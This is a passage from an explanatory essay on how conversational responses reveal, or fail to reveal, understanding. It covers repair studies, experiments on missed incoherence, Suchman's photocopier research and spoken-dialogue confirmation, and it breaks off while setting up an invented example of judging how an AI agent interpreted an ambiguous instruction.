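Schegloff shows how Betty changed her question to make it sound new. She left out "then", which had tied the first version to Ann's news about the bike. She said "Bud" because "he" could now have meant whoever had forbidden Ann to play, perhaps her doctor. She had also begun the first version with "oh", as people do when something has just occurred to them. This time she said "oh" only after Ann had answered, although by then she had known for several turns that Bud wasn't playing golf.

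Ann may never have found out that she had misunderstood. As far as she could tell, Betty's sympathy endorsed her understanding. Schegloff notes that people sometimes prefer to let a misunderstanding stand rather than repair it. A repair would have told Ann, just as she was describing her troubles, that Betty had been asking about something else. An analyst who stopped reading at "Awww" would have had no sign from Betty that anything was wrong. The evidence of the misunderstanding comes from Betty's second question, and a first speaker who cared less about the answer might not have asked again.

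### Why first speakers say nothing

Most uncorrected responses presumably need no correction, because the responder understood. When the responder did not understand, the first speaker may have had no way of knowing. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022) gives a true example. A travel agent booking a ticket for a man named Y. Bassok asked for his first initial and last name. He said "Y", and she replied, "Because we need it for the reservation." He realised that she had heard "why", so he told her that Y was his initial and spelled out B, A, S, S, O, K. She said OK and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass, apparently having heard the last two letters as "OK".

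Mr Bassok caught the first misunderstanding at once because the agent's reply made no sense as a response to an initial. She then apparently heard his last two letters as "OK". She replied "OK", which is what he would have expected if she had taken down the whole name, so he saw nothing to correct until the ticket came.

First speakers may also notice a misunderstanding and choose not to correct it. *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016) suggests that people often leave problems alone because interrupting or questioning someone spoils a pleasant conversation. How much a correction would spoil the conversation depends on what the first speaker would have to say. Annie could tell the engineer that she meant the roads without embarrassing anyone, but the wife whose husband may have missed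 her complaint about another couple would have had to say outright that she was complaining.

Sometimes the misunderstanding suits the first speaker. Schegloff mentions hidden agendas, which a speaker may not want to explain to a responder who has missed them. If a host asks a guest when the last train leaves, hoping he will go, and he thanks her for being thoughtful, she will probably accept the thanks rather than correct him.

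In a transcript these cases can all look the same, because the first speaker goes on to something else. To judge how much an uncorrected response proves, one needs to know how often people misunderstand, how often first speakers notice, and how often they then speak up. Researchers have measured things related to each of these rates, though mostly outside ordinary conversation.

### Counts of repair

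Colman and Healey (2011), in *The Distribution of Repair in Dialogue*, counted repairs in two collections of recorded talk. The first consisted of thirty informal conversations chosen at random from the British National Corpus, a large archive of English. In the second, the Map Task, one person described a route on a map to a partner, who tried to draw it on another map with somewhat different landmarks. The everyday conversations had 390 repairs in 1,934 turns, or about one every five turns. The Map Task had 7,977 repairs in 19,133 turns, or about one every two and a half.

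The most frequent repairs in both collections were repeats and restarts within the speaker's own turn. Colman and Healey left out fourth-position repair because it was too rare to compare. Schegloff and his colleagues had earlier claimed, without giving counts, that most repair happens early, and this pattern fits their claim.

A rate for third-position repair is harder to get from these data, because Colman and Healey coded a turn as third position whenever the speaker was editing or repeating something they had said before the other person spoke. In one of their examples, the person describing the route asks whether the partner has "the hot wells", hears that "they're over a bit", and adds, "or hot springs?" The category would also include third-turn repairs such as Ava's "Abnormal Psych".

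Later studies have mostly counted repairs at the earlier opportunities. In *Other-initiated repair in English*, Kendrick (2015) collected 227 cases of responders signalling trouble with the previous turn in 411 minutes of recordings, or roughly one every two minutes. According to *Better late than Now or Never* (2016), speakers revise what they are saying about once every 25 words. The nearest figures for corrections that follow a mistaken response are Mostovaia's, from German and Russian text messages.

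Even a perfect count of third-position repairs would not show how many misunderstandings had occurred. Humphreys-Jones (1986), in *An Investigation of the Types and Structure of Misunderstandings*, started from the misunderstandings instead, recording a hundred of them in a diary. The people involved had detected and resolved most of them, but the diary could include only misunderstandings that somebody had noticed.

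In the Map Task, unlike in ordinary conversation, researchers can check understanding by comparing the original route with the one the partner drew. The two routes differed by an average of 64 square centimetres when the partners knew each other and 79 when they did not, even though partners could ask questions and correct each other throughout. Some of the difference must come from clumsy drawing, but some probably comes from misunderstandings that neither partner corrected. Restarts by the person describing the route were the only kind of repair that independently predicted a more accurate drawing.

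### Do people notice when a reply makes no sense?

In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) tested this by secretly mixing up conversations. Pairs of students spent fifteen minutes discussing a cartoon of five famous people by instant message. Four times, for thirty seconds each, the software connected each student to someone from another pair, who was discussing a different cartoon. Galantucci and Roberts had described a similar mix-up to twenty students and professors beforehand, and all of them thought people would notice.

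Afterwards the students learned that some conversations had been crossed with others, and could win three dollars by guessing whether theirs was one of them. Galantucci and Roberts set aside six students whose answers were inconsistent. Thirteen of the other 34 (38 per cent) thought their conversation had been normal. The share was still 31 per cent among those who had clearly received messages that did not belong. Yet outsiders who knew what to look for could usually tell from the transcripts which conversations had been crossed.

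Some of the students who answered correctly may have been guessing, since six of the twenty in a comparison group said their conversations had been crossed when they had not. The samples were also small, so the true share of people who would miss such a mix-up could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to more than half.

In *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication* (2016), Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci controlled the oddity more closely by replacing one of the messages each student received. The students were looking at pictures of six famous people, and a student might read "of these six Oprahs kind of an icon for women like me", although Oprah Winfrey was not among the six. Other students received a message that made a partner they had just met in person seem to be of the opposite sex. Of the 68 students who gave consistent answers, 26 (again 38 per cent) had not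 noticed the oddity.

Roberts and colleagues also found that people noticed even less face to face. Thirty students each talked to someone who was secretly helping the experimenters, and the two had to rank silly questions, such as whether it would be better to live in a tree or a cave. While the student was silent, the helper said clearly, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." When the experimenters stopped the conversation a minute later, twenty of the thirty students said they had heard no nonsensical sentence. Of the ten who said they had, only one could pick it out from a list.

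That last result suggests a problem with asking people afterwards. A student may have noticed the sentence, taken it for a joke and forgotten it, or may have guessed there was one without hearing it. The questionnaires record what people could report after the conversation, which is not quite the same as what they noticed during it.

These experiments also differ from a first speaker's position after a mistaken response. The odd messages did not come from anyone misunderstanding the student, and they were more obviously odd than most mistaken responses, which tend to make sense on some other reading of what was said. The engineer's answer about shelters was at least a good answer to a question about shelters, so first speakers might miss more than these students did. On the other hand, Annie needed to know about the roads, while little depended on the silly questions. The experiments give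 reason not to assume that people notice whatever is plain in a transcript, but they do not measure how often people miss such things in ordinary conversation.

### Do speakers know whether they have been understood?

First speakers may also miss misunderstandings because they are too confident that they were clear. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud with one particular meaning in mind, then judge whether the listener had understood it. A typical sentence in such experiments is "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", in which either person could be riding. Speakers thought they had been understood more often than they were. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, put the share of speakers who overestimated at 80 per cent.

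Keysar and Henly also tested people who overheard the ambiguous sentence and knew its intended meaning. Unlike the speakers, they did not consistently overestimate how well it would be understood, so knowing the meaning does not seem to be enough to explain the speakers' error. Keysar therefore suspected an illusion of control. The University of Chicago Chronicle reports that he compared the speakers to people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they picked the numbers themselves. Speakers overestimated less when the ambiguity was in a single word, perhaps because they realised that intonation could not help.

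Lau and colleagues placed 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back and gave the speaker in each pair twelve phrases, each with four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?", for example, could be a friendly question, a hint of unfaithfulness, a suspicion that the other person was planning a surprise, or annoyance at someone half an hour late. Listeners chose the right meaning 44 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Speakers thought they had been understood 70 per cent of the time, and listeners thought they had understood 85 per cent of the time.

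Both people believed they had succeeded in 61 per cent of the rounds, but they were wrong in 48 per cent of those. So in nearly three rounds out of ten, the listener had misunderstood and neither person suspected it. Their confidence was only weakly related to whether the listener was right. Ren and colleagues found a still larger gap among 259 Spanish listeners who heard recordings in their own language. The listeners chose the right meaning 42 per cent of the time but believed they had done so 89 per cent of the time.

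The experimenters assigned the meanings at random, so listeners could not use the situation to work out which was likely. In ordinary life, somebody who has just arrived half an hour late has a good idea of what "What have you been up to?" means. The result therefore does not show that people misunderstand each other in three turns out of ten in everyday conversation.

Listeners also could not reply. If one had answered the friendly question with "I'm so sorry, the traffic was terrible", the speaker would have known at once that the listener had misunderstood. Third-position repair depends on such a response, so the experiments measure how badly people judge understanding without one. Lau and colleagues accept that their results are less certain to apply to conversation. They add that research on repair has rarely checked whether people end up with the right understanding, so nobody knows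 how many misunderstandings repair removes.

They also cite a study by Chang and colleagues (2010) of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift, when the incoming intern could presumably ask questions. For 60 per cent of the patients, the incoming intern did not pick out the piece of information that the departing intern considered most important, yet both thought the handover had gone well. These handovers are closer to ordinary talk, and much more depended on them than on a chat about famous people. But the result does not necessarily show misunderstanding, because two doctors can understand every word of a handover and still disagree about what matters most.

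### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how these things combine. Suppose that a share m of all responses rest on a misunderstanding, that the first speaker notices a misunderstanding with probability d, and that they correct a noticed one with probability r. Suppose also that nobody makes a needless correction like that of the daughter watering her mother's plants. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 responses in two imaginary settings, with m set at 0.10 in both.

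| | Frequent correction (d = 0.8, r = 0.7) | Infrequent correction (d = 0.3, r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that rest on a misunderstanding | 100 | 100 |
| Misunderstandings that the first speaker notices | 80 | 30 |
| Misunderstandings that the first speaker corrects | 56 | 15 |
| Misunderstandings left uncorrected | 44 | 85 |
| All uncorrected responses | 944 | 985 |
| Share of uncorrected responses that rest on a misunderstanding | 4.7% | 8.6% |

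In general, the chance that an uncorrected response rests on a misunderstanding is

m(1 − dr) / (1 − mdr)

The numerator is the share of responses that are misunderstandings and stay uncorrected, and the denominator is the share of all responses that stay uncorrected.

Almost all of the difference between the two settings comes from dr, the share of misunderstandings that first speakers correct, which is 56 per cent in the first setting and 15 per cent in the second. Before we know whether the first speaker objects, the estimated chance of a misunderstanding is 10 per cent in both settings. The lack of a correction cuts this by more than half in the first setting but hardly changes it in the second. If first speakers never corrected misunderstandings, the lack of a correction would not be evidence of understanding, and the chance of a misunderstanding would stay at 10 per cent.

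Because d and r are multiplied together, a high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other, so encouraging people to correct misunderstandings is of limited use when they don't notice most of them. If people in the second setting corrected every misunderstanding they noticed, they would still miss 70 of the 100, and 7.2 per cent of uncorrected responses would be based on a misunderstanding.

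The initial rate of misunderstanding also matters. If only 2 per cent of responses rested on a misunderstanding, then even with infrequent correction, about 1.7 per cent of uncorrected responses would rest on one, compared with 4.7 per cent in the first setting. Most uncorrected responses would be sound, mainly because people had understood each other in the first place, and the lack of an objection from the first speaker would add little evidence of understanding.

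In real conversation, d and r vary from one misunderstanding to the next. A first speaker is more likely to notice a misunderstanding when it would lead to a visibly different response, and more likely to correct it when the answer matters and the correction is easy to make. Annie had already stopped the engineer once, so the fact that she let him continue after "Broadway" is good evidence that he had understood.

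The health visitor's silence is much weaker evidence that the mother had understood her. The health visitor may have been hinting that the baby was hungry, or she may have stayed silent because she thought it tactless to tell a new mother that she was being defensive.

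## Whether the response settles what the first turn meant

To ask whether the mother understood the health visitor is to assume that the health visitor meant something definite when she said the baby was enjoying it. She may not have. She could have made the remark without deciding whether she was admiring him or asking about his meals, and left the parents to take it as they liked. Conversation analysts often write that people settle what a turn means in the course of the exchange, but this can mean any of three things:

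1. The response is evidence of how the responder took the turn.
2. If the first speaker does not correct the response, that understanding stands for the participants' purposes.
3. The exchange makes the meaning, so the turn had no settled meaning before it.

When the engineer pointed to the shelters, Annie had evidence that he thought she was asking about shelters. When he began his list with Broadway and she let him continue, they could both proceed on the understanding that she was asking about roads. But if the exchange creates the question's meaning, her question was about neither shelters nor roads until they had sorted it out. Someone can accept that responses are evidence of how a question was understood, and that people let understandings stand, without accepting that the exchange creates the meaning.

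### Who makes which claim

Heritage and Schegloff both hold that a response is evidence about the turn before it and that an understanding stands unless someone corrects it. Van Burgsteden cites Heritage's 1984 book for the view that the response is one source of such evidence. Robles cites a later chapter by Heritage for the view that people assume they understand each other until something suggests otherwise.

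It is harder to tell whether Schegloff thought the exchange makes the meaning. In his 1992 article, he called the person who acts and the person who responds "coproducers of an increment of interactional and social reality", which suggests that they make the meaning together. But on the same pages he wrote that the person who acted can intervene in what becomes "the effective understanding" of the action. An effective understanding is one that people go on to act on, and it can be wrong. He and Sacks had also written in 1973, in a passage that Mondada quotes, that a first speaker can see from the response that "what he intended was indeed understood", which presupposes that the speaker intended something beforehand.

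In *Confirming Allusions* (1996), Schegloff rejected the stronger view that a turn has no import apart from what the recipient makes of it. Some writers, whom he called interpretivists and constructionists, held this view and attributed it to conversation analysts as well. Schegloff objected that it would make misunderstanding impossible. If it were true, the engineer's answer would have made Annie's question one about shelters, and she would have had nothing to correct.

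The stronger view still has problems if its defenders say that a meaning takes three turns to make rather than two. On this version, Annie's correction made the question about roads, and the engineer misunderstood it in the sense that she overruled him. But Betty said "Awww" and let her sister Ann go on believing that the remark about golf was about Ann. Three turns had passed, so the remark should by then have been about Ann. Yet Betty next asked whether Bud had been playing, as one would expect if she had been asking about him all along. And if the third turn makes the meaning, nobody who says "I'm not criticizing" can be lying, because saying it would make it true. People evidently think otherwise, since they sometimes refuse to believe such denials.

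A weaker version is much easier to accept. Mondada, following Garfinkel, writes that instructions are always incomplete, and that following them "retrospectively and reflexively configures their meaning". When the car dealer told Marie to press the button, he did not say how hard or how many times. She pressed once, the screen changed and he started explaining, which settled that one press was enough. But if she had pressed the horn, he would presumably have stopped her. His instruction ruled out some actions from the start and left the two of them to settle the rest.

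Mondada also quotes the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's advice not to think of understanding as a mental process, but to ask when people say that they know how to go on. Wittgenstein was writing about what it is to understand something, though readers can easily mistake his advice for the view that exchanges make meanings. One can follow the advice and still hold that Annie's question was about roads when she asked it.

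### Responses as a research method

Researchers usually speak the language they study, so they could rely on their own sense of what each turn was doing. Responses are useful because they sometimes show that this sense was wrong. In one of Pomerantz's examples, which Schegloff retells, one speaker says of a woman, "She's a fox!" and the other replies, "Yeh, she's a pretty girl." Most readers would call that agreement. The first speaker then says, "Oh, she's gorgeous!" Speakers in several similar exchanges also restate the stronger praise, and Schegloff concludes that they hear the weaker praise as disagreement.

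The "hello" with which Americans answer the telephone is a similar case. It is a greeting word at the start of a conversation, where Sacks had said people greet each other, but Schegloff found that people treat it as an answer to the ring. One sign of this is that they often greet each other afterwards, which would be odd if they had just done so.

But Schegloff did not think that responses were enough. In the 1996 article he wrote that researchers should ideally do three things to show that a turn performed a particular action. They should say what the action is and test that description against awkward cases. They should show that the participants took the turn that way, usually from what they did next. And they should explain which features of the turn, such as its wording or its place in the conversation, made the action recognisable. This explanation holds even if the recipient failed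 to recognise the action on some occasion. The wife who asked why they had to go to the other couple's house may have made a recognisable complaint that her husband missed. Van Burgsteden adds that a turn has meaning even if no one responds to it.

Van Burgsteden reports Heritage's (2012) related point that a response can show that the responder treated a turn as a request, for example, but does little to show how they recognised it as one. When Loes reached for her desk calendar, Marty could tell that she thought he wanted to look something up, but not whether she had gone by his words, the time of year or what visitors usually asked her for. To find out how people recognise an action, researchers need to compare many cases. Van Burgsteden describes one approach, from Clayman and Gill (2012), in which researchers count the regular uses of an expression, noting where in the turn it comes,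 in what kind of sequence, and what speakers combine it with. She refers readers to Raymond and Robinson's *Evidencing conversation-analytic claims* (2024), a chapter in a handbook of the field's methods, for the limits of relying on the next turn.

Schegloff's main example in 1996 shows how far such comparison can go beyond the next turn. Evelyn tells her sister-in-law Rita on the telephone that she feels "a bissel verschickert", Yiddish for a little tipsy. Rita asks why, waits a moment, and says that Evelyn has had something to drink. Evelyn replies, "I had something to drink." She could have said "yeah" or "I did", so Schegloff wondered why she repeated the words. He collected a wide range of repeats and sorted them by who was repeating whom, how soon, and whether the repeat started something or answered it. He concluded that people who agree in this way are confirming both that the other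 person is right and that they themselves had already hinted as much.

Nobody could have worked this out from Rita's next turn, which is "Uh huh". The finding also counts against the view that exchanges create meanings because, if Schegloff is right, Evelyn was treating her meaning as something she had conveyed before Rita put it into words. Evelyn could in principle have been claiming to have given a hint when she hadn't, but she had just said that she was tipsy.

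Researchers also have to be careful with responses that seem to announce the moment of understanding, because people can say "Oh" well after they have learned something, as Betty did about the golf. Loes's "Oh, you want one" shows when she told Marty that her understanding had changed. It may have changed a little earlier, while he was still talking about the wall.

### A witness who avoids the question

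Responders may also understand a turn and choose not to show it. Van Burgsteden takes an example from Drew's study of the cross-examination of the alleged victim in a rape trial. The defence lawyer had been suggesting that she had reason to know the defendant wanted some kind of relationship with her. The lawyer then said that she knew at the time that the defendant was interested in her, and added, "didn't you?" After more than a second, she said that the defendant had asked her how she'd been, and "just stuff like that".

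As van Burgsteden explains, her answer describes the sort of greeting that passes between people who know each other slightly. This lets her avoid confirming the lawyer's suggestion and dispute what a jury might infer from it, without saying "no". To do this she must have seen where the question was leading, but someone who applied the next-turn method mechanically might conclude that she had taken it as a question about what the defendant said to her. An answer that hardly fits a question can therefore come from a fuller understanding of it than a plain "yes" would.

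The lawyer's next turn suggests the same. He repeated that he "just asked you how you'd been" and then asked whether the man had kissed her goodnight, rather than rephrasing the question as one might for a witness who had missed the point. This is a way to attack a rival version of events. The lawyer's response is not conclusive, because a cross-examiner might find it useful to treat an honest misunderstanding as an evasion. The best evidence that the witness was evading on purpose comes from outside these turns, from the earlier questions and from what she would have conceded by agreeing.

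Heritage and the witness's case point to the same correction to the method. A response directly shows how the responder chose to deal with the turn, not how they understood it. People usually deal with a turn according to how they understood it, so the difference usually doesn't matter. It matters most when they have something to lose by answering.

### The argument that nothing is ever established

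The linguists Talbot Taylor and Deborah Cameron raised a more general objection in *Analysing Conversation* (1987), which Schegloff summarises in a footnote to his 1992 article. If researchers have to base their analysis of each turn on the understanding the next turn displays, they must first know what the next turn was doing. For that they need the turn after it, and so on without end.

In the exchange "How are you?", "Fine", "That's good", a researcher can look at "Fine" to find out whether "How are you?" was a question. But "Fine" could have been a mutter to nobody in particular, so the researcher also has to look at "That's good", which might have been sarcastic or meant for somebody else in the room. Each later turn raises the same difficulty, and when the conversation stops, the last turn has no response. If only a response can settle what a turn was doing, then nothing settles the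 last turn, and so nothing settles any turn before it.

If the argument were sound, it would undermine much of conversation analysis. In *Spoken English*, a set of lecture notes on the field, Richards quotes Taylor and Cameron, who call the adjacency pair "the linchpin" of the whole model. They point out that accounts of openings, closings and repair all rely in some way on a first action and a response that shows how someone understood it. Richards finds this instructive but somewhat exaggerated.

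Schegloff answered that the argument had several difficulties, and he developed one of them. People do not have to trace an endless chain of later turns, because they can catch misunderstandings in third and fourth position. He therefore thought researchers were entitled to treat unrepaired understandings as ratified, partly because the participants do the same, at least until something in the talk gives them reason to reconsider.

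Third-position repair explains why people don't get stuck in practice. They have a chance to object, and if nobody does, they move on. But it does not answer the logical point. "That's good" accepts the answer "Fine" only if it expresses approval and is not, say, a sarcastic complaint about how little the other person has said. To see that nobody has made a repair, a researcher must be able to tell repairs from other turns. A researcher who could learn what a turn was doing only from the next turn could not do this, because identifying each turn would require first identifying the one after it.

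A better answer follows from what Schegloff wrote in 1996, although he was not discussing Taylor and Cameron. He distinguished the researcher, who can look at the response, from the responder, who has to produce it. The responder's understanding "clearly cannot be so grounded, for that would presume its own outcome". Before the engineer answered Annie, he had to go by her words, the map in front of them and whatever they had been discussing. If responders can understand a turn without seeing the response to it, researchers who know the language and enough about the occasion can, in principle, do the same.

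The chain then never has to start, because a researcher can recognise "Fine" as a likely answer to "How are you?" from the words and their position. "That's good" makes this reading more likely. The reading might still be wrong, and a later turn might show that, but evidence can be useful without being certain. The argument is more damaging to the view that a response gives the previous turn its meaning. On that view, "Fine" would need a meaning before it could give one to "How are you?", and it would have to get that meaning from "That's good", which has none yet either.

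### What researchers bring to a recording

If researchers may recognise actions for themselves, the results depend partly on the researchers. Schegloff hoped to limit this by keeping to what the participants displayed. Weber (2003) argued in *There Is No Objective Subjectivity in the Study of Social Interaction* that Schegloff could not succeed. Schegloff had described conversation as an object that researchers can study in its own terms. He advised them to start by noticing something in a recording, collect possible examples generously, and then give reasons for each one they exclude. Weber replied that researchers have already made many choices by the time they notice anything, including whom to record and where to put the camera. In the 1960s they concentrated on telephone calls, which Weber attributes more to the technology of the time than to the nature of conversation.

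Weber used repair as his main example. Schegloff defined repair by its purpose, dealing with trouble. But nobody can directly observe a purpose or another person's trouble. In one of Weber's recordings, a guest named Theo tells his host, Curt, where he and his wife are staying in town. Curt expresses surprise and picks out the part that puzzles him, and Theo corrects what he had said. A researcher can hear Curt's surprise but has to infer that he was having trouble. Weber therefore thought that researchers must have been relying on some audible or visible feature they had never specified. He suggested that in repair a speaker interrupts what is going on and goes back to earlier talk.

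Weber cited conversation analysts' move from "correction" to "repair" as a case in which recordings had changed their ideas, so he was not accusing them of simply finding what they were looking for. His objection also does not undermine the participants' own corrections. Annie said that she didn't mean the shelters, and the engineer changed his answer, without being influenced by how a sociologist would later define repair.

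But Weber's point limits what a researcher can conclude from a correction. A recording shows that Annie cut into the engineer's answer and went back to her question. The researcher has to infer that he had misunderstood her, though the inference is easy here. In other cases it rests almost entirely on the first speaker's claim to have been misunderstood, and the speaker may have reasons for making that claim.

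### What "I didn't mean that" can do

Someone who says "I didn't mean that" may be reporting what they had in mind, deciding something they had left vague, or backing away from what they did mean.

Annie was almost certainly reporting what she had meant. She corrected the engineer before he had finished pointing, she would have gained nothing by pretending, and she then used the list of roads he gave her. The civil defence director's case is less clear. He asked about the weather a second time in plainer terms, but he may never have considered how technical an answer he wanted until he heard one that was too technical. If so, he was deciding what his question required rather than remembering it, which would have been reasonable, since he was the one who needed the information.

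Schegloff's wording allows for the possibility that a speaker who corrects a misunderstanding did mean what they now deny. Among the kinds of misunderstanding in his 1992 article, he lists taking as a complaint "something claimed as otherwise intended", which leaves open whether it was otherwise intended. He also calls Bee's serious reply to the question about parking a "claimable misunderstanding". In these terms, Dan claimed not to be criticizing Al, and Portia claimed not to be asking her sister to visit. Schegloff's analysis of how they corrected the responder does not depend on whether either of them was telling the truth.

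Robles studied how people use such claims to get out of trouble. She used more than fifty hours of video from three American states, including home movies, and chose her examples from a larger collection of misunderstandings. In one, Jill has a cold and is visiting her friend Christa. She coughs twice and says that Christa gave her a mean look. Christa says no, it was a concerned look. She makes the face again, then puts it into words: "I hope you feel better soon, my dear friend."

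According to Robles, the new face was much like the old one, and Christa's explanation may have been ironic. Jill had also worried earlier that day that Christa wouldn't want her to come over sick, so Christa may well have been annoyed. By treating the problem as a misread expression, she could disagree with Jill without having to discuss whether Jill should have stayed at home. Robles cannot show that Christa was annoyed, but does not need to, because the correction would have been equally useful to a friend whether or not she was concerned.

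Another example comes from a dinner for three couples. Jane tells the table that she heard Nicky whisper a crude phrase while Nicky was in the kitchen with John, who is married to someone else. The phrase could be a request for sex or an expression of dismay. John says that this is "classic Jane", taking things out of context. Nicky picks up a wine bottle and says that she was looking at it at the time, because it was almost empty. She repeats the phrase, stressing the second word, where Jane had stressed the first, so that it sounds like dismay. Robles comments that this is "not really a 'misunderstanding'", because Nicky is rejecting Jane's joking insinuation about her and John. Nicky's explanation helps her do this, but it may also be exactly what happened.

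The other person may accept a claimed misunderstanding without believing it. In a home movie, a girl named Sam is eating a candy ring, and her older sister, who is filming, asks where her own is. Sam says her sister didn't get one. After some questions, Sam concedes that the ring she is eating is probably her sister's, and says, "I didn't know." Her sister says, "Oh yeah, you already ate yours and you didn't know." She asks whose Sam thought it was, gets no answer, and tells her she's dumb.

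The sarcasm suggests that the sister did not believe Sam. Robles argues that she still settled for treating the incident as a stupid mistake, because accusing Sam of knowingly taking the ring would probably have started an argument. Both sisters could accept that version. An outsider who saw only that the sister had dropped the matter might think the explanation had satisfied her.

These are a few chosen cases, and Robles does not estimate how often people make such claims insincerely. But they show that a correction can settle how people will proceed without settling what the first speaker meant. Once Dan had said he wasn't criticizing, Roger could not easily go on defending Al without implying that Dan was insincere. Dan had that much authority because the remark was his, but he could not change what he had been doing when he made it.

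First speakers usually know their own intentions best, which is a good reason to believe Annie about the roads. But they are also the most likely to gain by misreporting those intentions. Their word is therefore weakest as evidence in cases such as complaints and insults, where people most often need it. It helps to look at what the speaker does elsewhere, such as Betty's second question about Bud.

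Responders can also refuse to go along with a first speaker. Jane, for example, kept insisting on what she had heard in the kitchen until the others talked over her. In Robles's last example, Kelsey tells Matt he was "kind of sassy" when he came to pick her up. He denies it, then says maybe he was, and then says he was because she always calls when he is already on his way and driving in the snow. Later he asks whether she thinks it's courteous to check on somebody every five minutes, and adds, "I mean, don't take it the wrong way." Kelsey tells him he has taken it "to a whole other level" and that she doesn't want to talk about it.

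## Reading a machine's action as its interpretation of an instruction

People also look for signs of understanding in how machines respond, even when the machines can't see or hear them. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (a 1985 research report, published as a book in 1987) records what happened when people did this with a photocopier.

### A photocopier that gave instructions

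The copier was large and complicated, and it had a computerised help system. Users first answered questions on a screen about their originals and the copies they wanted. The system matched their answers to a stored procedure and displayed the instructions a few at a time. The last step in each display was an action that the machine's sensors could register, such as closing a cover, and that action brought up the next display. The sensors registered little else, and could not even detect whether there was a document on the glass.

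Suchman filmed people using the system for the first time. Some worked in pairs, so she could hear them tell each other what they thought was going on. She set out each recording in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, the few actions it could detect, what it then displayed, and the designers' reason for that display.

In this arrangement the machine gives the instruction and the person responds, so the machine's next display comes where a first speaker would accept or correct the response. Users treated it that way, taking a new instruction to mean that they had done the last step correctly and silence to mean that they had not finished it. If an instruction came up again, they thought either that they should repeat the step or that they had done it wrong.

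These expectations come from conversation, and they often helped people. One pair was told to take their copies from the output tray but removed the originals from the document handler. Nothing happened for fifteen seconds. Then one of them said "Oh," looked at the instruction again and found the output tray.

Another pair, copying from a bound document, mistook a return to the previous instruction for approval. The display told them to slide the document cover over the document, but they closed the whole Bound Document Aid, the larger part that contained the cover. This returned the machine to an earlier state, so it again displayed the instruction for opening the aid. One of them had just pointed out that the cover was supposed to go to the left, but when the display changed, she decided that her partner must have done it correctly. The partner laughed and admitted to having "just banged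 it down".

Suchman argues that conversation has nothing quite like this loop. If someone repeats a request after we have done what they asked, we look for something wrong with what we did. These users were expecting a new instruction, so they did not notice at first that this one was a repeat.

In another case the machine's response fitted two understandings. Two people wanted four copies of a multi-page document. They loaded only the first page, apparently because older copiers took one page at a time, and the machine made four copies of it. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, looking at the display. A person who knew the copier would have realised from her question that she had misunderstood the procedure. The display showed only that the copies had been made, which she could take as a yes. She put in the second page. The machine had not finished the first job, so it displayed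 an instruction to remove the original, and she took this to describe what she had just done. She then waited for the machine, which would do nothing until she took the page out.

Sometimes the machine's response seemed to fit what a user had said, even though it had nothing to do with the user. One woman was asking where the Bound Document Aid was when a picture of it appeared. The picture appeared because the machine had finished setting its control panel, but to her it seemed to answer her question.

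Suchman also uses an experiment by Garfinkel to explain the success of DOCTOR, an early program that people conversed with by typing. In the experiment, students asked questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who could answer only yes or no and did so at random. The students took the answers as advice, and when two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in between or had some deeper reason. People can evidently find an interpretation of their words in a response that does not depend on those words.

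The copier's users also had trouble correcting it. In conversation, people who have already done what someone asks usually say so first, and show it only if saying so isn't enough. Saying "We did that" had no effect on the copier. One pair had already made an unbound master copy of their document, but the machine kept repeating the instruction to make one. They tried raising and lowering a part of the machine, hoping "it'll think we're done". Then they went back to the opening questions and changed their answer to say that the document was not bound, which worked because the system could register that correction.

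### Systems that repeat what they heard

Designers of telephone services gave callers more evidence of how the system had interpreted their words. With implicit confirmation, the system repeats what it heard as part of its next question, so the caller can object. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) gives an example from a Dutch train timetable service. A caller asks to travel from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system asks what day the caller wants to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum. The question moves the call forward while showing the caller that the system has the wrong destination.

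The caller says "Reuver" again, and the system's next question is about Utrecht. After two more attempts, the system asks, "So you want to travel from Eindhoven to Zutphen today at 20.00?" This is explicit confirmation, since the question's only purpose is to check. The caller eventually got the right train times.

Implicit confirmation saves time when the system has heard correctly, because the caller just answers the question. When the system has misheard, the caller has to answer the question and reject an assumption built into it. Krahmer and colleagues studied 120 calls by 20 people to two such services. Of 116 implicit confirmations, 29 contained a mistake because the system had either misheard or wrongly assumed something, such as that the caller wanted to travel that day.

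Callers replied to 26 of these 29 questions. Of those replies, 92 per cent corrected the mistake, but only 15 per cent contained a word like "no". The replies averaged seven words, compared with three after a correct question. A system that checked only for words like "no" would therefore have missed most of the corrections.

The 92 per cent figure is based on few cases, and it is also flattering because Krahmer and colleagues had first set aside 44 of their 487 exchanges. Those 44 included exchanges in which a caller accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose, which are exactly the misunderstandings that first speakers leave uncorrected. The figure shows how callers respond when they don't let a mistake pass, but is much weaker evidence of how often they let one pass.

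Silence also caused problems. One caller asked to travel on the first day of Christmas, and the system asked, "What time do you want to travel on July 12?" When the caller said nothing, the system apologised for not having understood and repeated the question with the same date. A person might have wondered whether the caller was silent because the date was wrong.

Speech recognition has improved enormously since then, so these error rates are out of date, but the weakness of implicit confirmation doesn't depend on them. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers of dialogue systems, warns that users may not notice a mistake in an implicit confirmation, may be unsure how to correct it, or may be reluctant to try. It recommends the method only when the system is confident and a mistake would do little harm.

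### When an action reveals an interpretation

People now give instructions in ordinary words to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks using other software. Most are built on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text. An agent often responds to an instruction with an action, and the person then has to judge from that action how the agent interpreted the instruction.

Suppose someone tells an agent to "clean up the test files", which could mean tidying them or deleting them. Based on what people usually mean, an observer thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the agent will interpret the instruction as "tidy" and a 0.3 chance that it will choose "delete". The agent has a 0.9 chance of deleting the files if it interprets the instruction as "delete", and a 0.1 chance if it interprets it as "tidy", perhaps through a faulty command. These numbers are invented.

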